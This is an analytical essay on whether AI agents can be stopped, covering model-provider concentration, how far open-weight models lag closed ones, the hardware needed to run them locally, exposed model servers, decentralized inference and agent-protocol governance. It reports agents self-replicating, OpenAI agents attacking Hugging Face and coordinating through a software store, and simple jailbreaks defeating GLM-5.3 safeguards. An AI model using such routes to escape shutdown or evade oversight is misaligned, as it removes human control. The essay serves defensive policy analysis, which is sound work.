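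Substitutes are also less capable on average than the best models. In a later post, Tunguz (2026) examined the models that accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's named tokens in the week of August 10. Weighted by use, they scored about 23% below the best available model on tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. They cost about 50 cents per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5. Most of the work on OpenRouter evidently doesn't need the best model, so its users could switch between cheap models with little loss, but an agent that does need the best model has far fewer alternatives.

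The makers of the best models therefore have the most power over agents doing the hardest work. They have much less power over a fraudulent sales agent that only needs to write convincing messages, since dozens of models can do that.

### What the routing services miss

Many large customers also deal directly with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Tunguz points out that this traffic never enters OpenRouter's rankings, which biases them against proprietary models. The same applies to Vercel's index. Neither service counts traffic from models that operators run on their own hardware, which biases the figures in favor of proprietary models.

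Other figures suggest that the missing traffic is very large. In November, the hosting company Fireworks announced it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers had customized. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) treats this as only one part of Fireworks' business and expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion a day. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter handles a little over 8 trillion a day, about a fifth of Fireworks' customized-model traffic alone.

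Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, and it can close an account like any other provider. Its size shows that an operator can leave both DeepSeek's own servers and OpenRouter and still depend on a company with an office and a bank account. Lambert uses Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI as the main indicators of the business of serving open models. But he calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", and he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft report open-weight models separately from the rest of their model business.

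Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, which manages other businesses' spending. Among the American businesses in that data, the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. This supports the view that companies beyond Vercel and OpenRouter are also moving to cheaper models. However, some of those cheaper models may also be proprietary, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell cheaper models too.

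Finished products seem to depend more on a few companies. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agent products for the *2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Someone who buys a ready-made agent often can't change its model and has to rely on the developer to do it. However, the index counts products rather than use, and it predates the rapid rise of open-weight models in the summer of 2026.

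### The machines that agents run on

An agent that can switch models in a minute still needs a computer to run its own program. The figures on hosting are less direct, because a hosting company usually doesn't know which of its customers' programs are agents.

Cloud computing is only moderately concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These three contributed 0.14 to the HHI. Every other company was much smaller, so the full index was about 0.15, below the official registry's 0.275 and well below Sohail's 0.736.

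A company's share of cloud spending is a poor estimate of its share of agents. Cloud spending includes things like company databases and the training of new models, while an agent's own program needs only a small, cheap server. A budget hosting company with a tiny share of spending could therefore host a large share of agents.

Researchers can observe concentration more directly with OpenClaw, because some of its installations are visible on the public internet. At the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 of them. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that one company could have switched off thousands of agents.

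A scan like this finds only the installations that accept connections from the public internet. A router normally hides a home computer, and careful owners hide their rented servers too. Scans therefore overstate the share of OpenClaw agents that run at cloud companies.

The January count also came before much of OpenClaw's growth. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's traffic from Chinese addresses rose by 1,436% in a month during a second wave of popularity in March. By late April, more than 360,000 people had starred the project on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, and Li and colleagues caution against using them to measure business use. They also classified more than 50 programs derived from OpenClaw, which a scan for OpenClaw itself could miss.

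OpenClaw shows how quickly dependence on one supplier can end. Li and colleagues record that the first version, from November 2025, ran only on Macs and used only Claude. Anthropic could in principle have stopped every copy by refusing its requests. The version released on January 29, just before most users arrived, let owners choose among models from different companies. Since then, no single provider has been able to stop all OpenClaw agents.

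### What a direct measurement would look like

Market shares show how many agents a company could affect, but not how many would stay stopped. To find that out, someone would have to withdraw a service, count the agents that stop, and check how many are still stopped after an hour, a day and a week. Nobody is known to have done this for a large group of agents.

A model provider that closes an account can't easily tell whether the agent has stopped running or moved to a competitor, because the provider's servers stop getting requests either way. A routing service has more information because it handles requests to many providers. In June, Vercel's records could have shown which model each Fable 5 customer used next and how soon, but its monthly reports don't include those details.

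These figures also don't isolate agents that deal with each other directly over A2A or ANP. Such agents might use the same few providers as everyone else, or their operators might be unusually keen to avoid large companies. A study could survey a sample of these agents, or infer their hosts from the addresses on their Agent Cards. The cards would show who hosts each agent's public address but not which model it uses, so an agent that had switched to an open-weight model on its owner's computer would look the same from outside as one that still used Claude.

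## Whether locally run open-weight models make the protocol irrelevant

The dishonest pump dealer could move the whole operation into a garage, with the agent's program on one computer and an open-weight model on GPUs that the dealer owns. No model provider or hosting company could then stop the agent. It is tempting to conclude that the protocol such an agent uses no longer matters:

1. Open-weight models are capable enough to do serious harm.
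2. People can run them on hardware that no provider controls.
3. The agent can replace anything else that a company withdraws, such as a domain name or a payment account.
4. Therefore the design of agent protocols doesn't affect whether anyone can halt such an agent.

A companion argument is that the protocol doesn't matter for agents that use hosted models either, because the model provider can refuse their next request whether they use A2A, ANP or no protocol. If both arguments are right, anyone who wants agents to remain stoppable should work on models and hardware and ignore protocols.

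### How capable open-weight models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows how far these models trail the best closed ones, mainly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November.

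Researchers have measured hacking ability more closely than most other dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also gave it a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company could be harder to attack.

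CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, reached a similar view. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The estimates so far are:

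| Source and date | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ too much to show whether the gap is closing. But AISI, which used its own tests throughout, found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025.

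A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each.

GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

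Open-weight models are therefore capable enough to do serious harm, at least by hacking. Fraud takes less ability, since the pump dealer's agent mainly has to write convincing orders.

### What attackers use in practice

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

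The programs check a network for possible weaknesses quickly and exhaustively. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and thought ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

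Martin's report doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so we can't tell how many a model provider could have interrupted. A reseller's customers still depend on a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and an attacker who uses an open model may depend on a company that hosts it. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show that many attackers own the hardware their models run on.

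### The hardware for a leading model

A model's size largely determines who can run it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Operators can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in four bits (half a byte) instead of eight, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows only the memory needed to store the parameters. A running model needs more to keep track of its current task.

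| Model size | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | An ordinary gaming computer |
| 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | One high-end gaming GPU |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Four or more Nvidia H200s |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Two machines with eight H200s each |

The two machines for Kimi K3 would each cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Together they can draw about 20 kilowatts, more than a dozen average American homes use. A company could easily house them, but a garage would need special wiring and cooling.

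A hosted copy is far cheaper for most purposes. AISI estimated that one of its 100-million-token hacking tests cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. If a suitable machine costs $300,000, the same money would pay for about 6,500 such tests with GLM-5.2. An operator who buys the machine is paying mainly for privacy or protection against being cut off.

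Models that fit on consumer hardware are weaker than the best models available. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch has not updated the figure since, so it may no longer hold.

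The evidence for the first two premises therefore concerns different models. The dangerous hacking results come from models like GLM-5.3, and leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, while the models anyone can run at home are much smaller. Both premises are already true of fraud, for which a small model is enough, and of hacking by a group that can afford machines to run the large models.

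More people may soon be able to run capable models at home. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that in roughly 18 months, one gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. This is a forecast, and Osman's company has an interest in local AI. If it is right, by about the end of 2027 home computers will run models as capable as one that needed a data center machine in mid-2026.

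### Model servers open to the internet

Nobody knows how many people run models on their own hardware, because a properly configured installation can't be seen from outside. Researchers can count the installations that owners have exposed to the internet, usually through a mistaken setting. In most counts, they look for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models.

*Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Other counts vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600, of which 1,500 answered a test question. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a search by the security company Cisco Talos and got a much higher number. NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026) relays an estimate by the security company Cyera.

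| Count | Date | Exposed servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Roughly 300,000 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in method. SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared at any time, including the 36% it saw only once. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. insecurestack attributes part of the increase since September to improvements in the search engine.

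Most of these servers couldn't run a leading model. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the models used four-bit compression. Still, nearly half the servers offered models that could call tools, and at least 201 had instructions that removed the models' safety restrictions. An attacker who finds an open server can use it for free while its owner pays for the electricity.

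SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could switch these servers off. That is true of the group as a whole, but companies could disable or disconnect many of the individual servers. About 32% were at the largest cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where an internet provider can cut the connection but not stop the model. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

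### One model across many homes

People without a large machine could pool smaller ones. In decentralized inference, each computer holds a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. Petals, a research project from 2022, ran a model with 176 billion parameters over the internet this way, producing about one token per second.

Suppose 50 gaming computers each hold 28 gigabytes of a four-bit copy of Kimi K3. If passing the result from one computer to the next takes 40 milliseconds, a token takes at least two seconds and a 500-token reply about 17 minutes. That is too slow for most break-ins but fast enough to write fraudulent orders. The network could work on many replies at once, but each would still take just as long.

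No single owner could halt this model for good if others held the same layers. With three copies of every part, the network would have 150 computers, but investigators could stop the model by finding and disconnecting the three that held any one part. It would restart once another computer loaded that part's 28 gigabytes, which takes about four minutes on a one-gigabit connection. To keep the model stopped, investigators would have to find replacements faster than volunteers could add them.

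Groups have also begun to train models together over the public internet. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) mentions one such model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. It also cites an earlier paper that uses the name "No-Off Problem" for the risk that no participant can stop a model that many of them train together.

Shared models like these depend heavily on protocols, because the computers need rules for finding one another, dividing up the layers and excluding anyone who returns false results. Those rules can let owners see what kind of work their computers are supporting and refuse it, or can hide that information from them. But these are rules for sharing computing power, which A2A and ANP don't provide.

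### Replacing everything else

Under the third premise, a service is either replaceable or not, but how long replacement takes also matters. Suppose the dealer's agent needs a domain, a business credential and a bank account before manufacturers will trade with it. A new domain takes ten minutes, a credential takes a day and a bank account takes three weeks. If the agent loses all three at once, it can't trade for three weeks, because the bank account takes the longest to replace.

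During those weeks the agent keeps running in the garage. Losing these services never threatened its process, so the premise isn't needed to show that nobody can halt it that way. The premise would have to show that the agent can keep doing harm, but it supports that claim much less well, because a faster computer or a better model can't replace a manufacturer that refuses the order.

The agent might also replace its hardware by copying itself to other people's machines. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that AI agents' success rate at replicating themselves had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. The targets were deliberately weak, so the result doesn't show how well agents would do against well-maintained computers. Researchers linked to the University of Toronto have studied an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine.

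An agent that hijacks machines avoids the identity checks that hampered models in the 2025 *RepliBench* tests, but its model still has to fit on the machines it hijacks. The exposed Ollama servers suggest that there are plenty of poorly protected computers, though most are suited to small models. An agent that needs a trillion-parameter model can run on far fewer machines, and the owners of such expensive machines are more likely to notice unauthorized use.

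### Finding the right provider

No message format can prevent a provider from closing an account, so the companion argument on hosted agents is correct about the mechanism, but the provider has to know which account to close.

OpenAI controlled the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, but at first it didn't know that its agents were responsible. A protocol couldn't have given OpenAI more power to shut them down, but with a reliable label on the agents' traffic, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact.

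A manufacturer that receives a fraudulent order over A2A can see the buyer's messages but not which company runs the buyer's model, so it might have to ask several providers to search their records. A protocol could instead require each agent to carry a sealed reference to its account that only its provider can read. The manufacturer would send the reference with its complaint, and the provider could find the account without revealing the customer's name to anyone else.

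Honest operators would include such a reference, but a dishonest one might omit or forge it. The provider would therefore have to sign the reference, and manufacturers would have to reject orders without a signed one. They would then also reject orders from honest businesses that run their own models, because those businesses have no provider to sign for them.

### What a protocol still decides

For an agent in a garage, a protocol can affect what happens between the agent and everyone else:

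| Question | A permissive design | A stricter design |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be identified? | Anyone with a new cryptographic key can trade | The key belongs to a company or person whom someone has checked |
| Can anyone revoke a credential? | It works until it expires | The other side checks it before each order |
| What do the agents record? | Each side keeps whatever it likes | Both sides keep a signed copy of the deal |
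| How fast can agents find each other? | A new agent can contact every seller at once | A new agent can contact only a few sellers a day |
| Can honest agents refuse a bad one? | Each seller has to discover the fraud for itself | Sellers can check signed warnings from others |

Suppose the dealer's agent contacts 1,000 sellers an hour and 1% of them ship pumps on credit, which makes ten frauds an hour. If a warning takes a day to reach the other sellers, the dealer commits about 240 more frauds after the first complaint. Cutting the delay to five minutes reduces that to about one, even though the agent's process runs just as well as before.

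Warnings help only if the agent can't easily return under another name. If new identities are free, the dealer can create one for every order and start each with a clean record. Sellers could refuse all newcomers, but that would also shut out honest new businesses. A stricter protocol has to make identities expensive enough to deter the dealer but still affordable for a small workshop.

The stricter designs have other drawbacks. Anyone who steals a signed record of every deal can see what a company buys and at what price. Dishonest sellers can misuse warnings to harm competitors, much as they can cheaply post false reviews in ERC-8004's reputation registry. Whoever checks identities can also exclude people, and a government could order them to do so.

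### Halting a process and ending an activity

The argument that locally run models make the protocol irrelevant is nearly right about halting. A2A, ANP and MCP have no command that can end a process on someone else's computer, and if they had one, the operator could delete it. Only someone who can reach the garage, its power supply or the dealer can stop the agent there.

Halting an agent is often a means to an end, though. The manufacturers want the fraud to stop, and they don't mind if the agent keeps writing orders that nobody accepts. An activity that needs many agents to cooperate can end while all of them are still running.

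How much the protocol matters therefore depends on whose cooperation the activity needs. Fraudulent trade needs honest sellers, and schemes to manipulate an agent marketplace or hire other agents under false pretenses also need honest participants. If those participants use a protocol that lets them recognize and refuse a dishonest party, that party has to follow the protocol's rules or lose access to them.

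An agent looking for weak servers can ignore A2A and ANP because hacking doesn't need the victim's agreement. A group of such agents can communicate through anything they can all write to, as OpenAI's July agents did through a software store. Better agent protocols can do little about this kind of activity beyond helping victims warn one another.

Some hostile agents matter more to an attack than others. Activity in the July attack fell considerably after its main coordinators stopped. A protocol that concentrates coordination in a few agents gives defenders better targets than one in which any agent can take over. But attackers choose how their agents communicate, so defenders can't count on that advantage.

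### When there is nobody left to order

Hu and Rong dispute the irrelevance argument. They maintain that the rules built into protocols matter most when nobody can reach a person responsible for the agent, because there is then no one to enforce laws or orders against.

They observe that every major framework for governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act, assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator. Decentralization can remove that party at six layers: the model's weights, its training, the computers it runs on, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity and its ownership. No layer has to be completely decentralized. An agent with a downloaded model, an anonymous wallet and a machine from a compute market may already be beyond the reach of these frameworks.

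Hu and Rong distinguish two ways an order can fail. In an accountability gap, nobody can find a person to give the order to. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities have found the right person, but that person can't change the running system.

Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency mixer. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but its smart contracts kept running. American sanctions did not stop the contracts either, but research cited by Hu and Rong shows that the sanctions sharply reduced the mixer's use because other companies complied with them.

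#### Rules that punish and rules that prevent

Hu and Rong borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A regulative rule governs something people can already do, as a speed limit governs driving. A driver can break the limit and pay a fine. A constitutive rule defines what counts as doing the thing at all. If a chess player moves a bishop like a rook, the move doesn't count, even if no one punishes it.

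Most AI law is regulative and therefore needs someone to punish. A protocol can apply constitutive rules to an agent without knowing who owns it. Hu and Rong give two examples from Ethereum:

- ERC-8004, the agent registry, makes registration a condition of building a reputation. An unregistered agent has no standing that other agents in the system can look up.
- ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent commerce, holds a client's payment in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the work is done. An optional addition can refuse to let a job start if an agent's reputation is too low.

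If the pump trade worked this way, the dealer's agent couldn't order on credit. It would have to put the money into the contract first, and the contract would pay the seller only after an evaluator confirmed delivery. The fraudulent order would never go through, so no court would have to find the dealer.

#### How far the argument goes

These rules apply only to agents that use the protocol. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents can move to a blockchain with looser rules, but argue that persuading the relatively few people who build blockchains and secure chips is easier than finding countless anonymous operators. Their argument is plausible for a market that depends on one blockchain, but an agent running on its operator's own hardware doesn't need a blockchain to send email or attack a server.

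The rules are also only as reliable as the information they use. A reputation threshold won't stop an agent that can buy a good reputation for a few cents, and the dealer could try to get an accomplice appointed as the evaluator. Hu and Rong present both standards as early experiments, and neither standard has yet proven able to exclude a determined fraudster.

Tornado Cash is also an imperfect analogy for an AI agent, because a blockchain can run the mixer's contracts but not a large language model. Even the Spore.fun agents, another of Hu and Rong's examples, run on machines that their owners can switch off. The incapacitation gap exists when nobody can find those machines, or when new copies appear faster than they can be taken down.

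Hu and Rong's argument works best for the protocols of compute markets. They suggest that a protocol could require agents to present verifiable identifiers before they get computing power. A market could also make every job renew its permission each hour and stop any agent whose permission had lapsed. Such a protocol could halt agents that use the market, but not one running on a computer in the dealer's garage.

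Someone would have to decide which agents lose permission. Hu and Rong worry that protocol designers could become unaccountable rulers, and they set four conditions. The designers need legitimate authority, people must be able to challenge and change the rules, the rules must be understandable, and no small group may use them to dominate everyone else. The second condition is hard to combine with code that nobody can alter, but a blockchain rule is difficult to evade because nobody can alter its code.

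### Identify the agents, withhold the weights or release them

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He expects developers to keep building the abilities such agents need because those abilities are commercially useful, and says some well-funded people have told him they intend to release such agents deliberately. He thinks banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent this, and that people may need more of those models to defend themselves.

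Ball doesn't want to ban self-sovereign agents, because a ban would push agents that could earn money legally toward crime. He proposes that every agent have a lasting identifier, linked to a person if it has an owner. Businesses could then blacklist agents that commit crimes and freeze their assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. Ball would preserve anonymous speech but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power.

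Ball's proposal depends on these agents needing expensive computing power, which he calls the one natural limit on them. An agent that has to earn money has a reason to stay off the blacklist, but it loses that reason if it steals its computing power or a human supporter pays the electricity bill. Ball also concedes that nobody has come close to building the identity system, and he doubts that the US government could lead the effort successfully.

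In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for intervening earlier, before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development. Barnett reasons that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Governments can realistically monitor large training sites, but after a release of the weights they would have to monitor every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

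Barnett therefore accepts much of the argument that local models make the protocol irrelevant, but treats it as a reason to control hardware and training while that is still possible. The proposals include tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. Current models could stay in use because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. The plan requires the United States and China to verify each other's compliance, and Barnett thinks their leaders are unlikely to accept that today.

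Defenders of open weights argue that people benefit from models nobody can withdraw. AISI, which also warns of the risks, lists the benefits as private use, adaptation to particular tasks, safety research and a dependable base that a provider can't change or discontinue. A manufacturer with its own model would have kept working through the June suspension of Fable 5. The dealer in the garage gets the same independence, and no license or download page can limit it to the manufacturer.

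Open models can also help victims. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Fasano and colleagues criticize the release of GLM-5.3 but accept that it can help defenders.

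Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim is overstated and that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Papadatos argues that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

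The months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent matter most to organizations like that hospital. If the lag is four to seven months, a software company with early access to the closed model has time to find and fix many weaknesses. The hospital must then install the fixes before an open-weight model can exploit those weaknesses, and many hospitals take longer than that to replace an old system.
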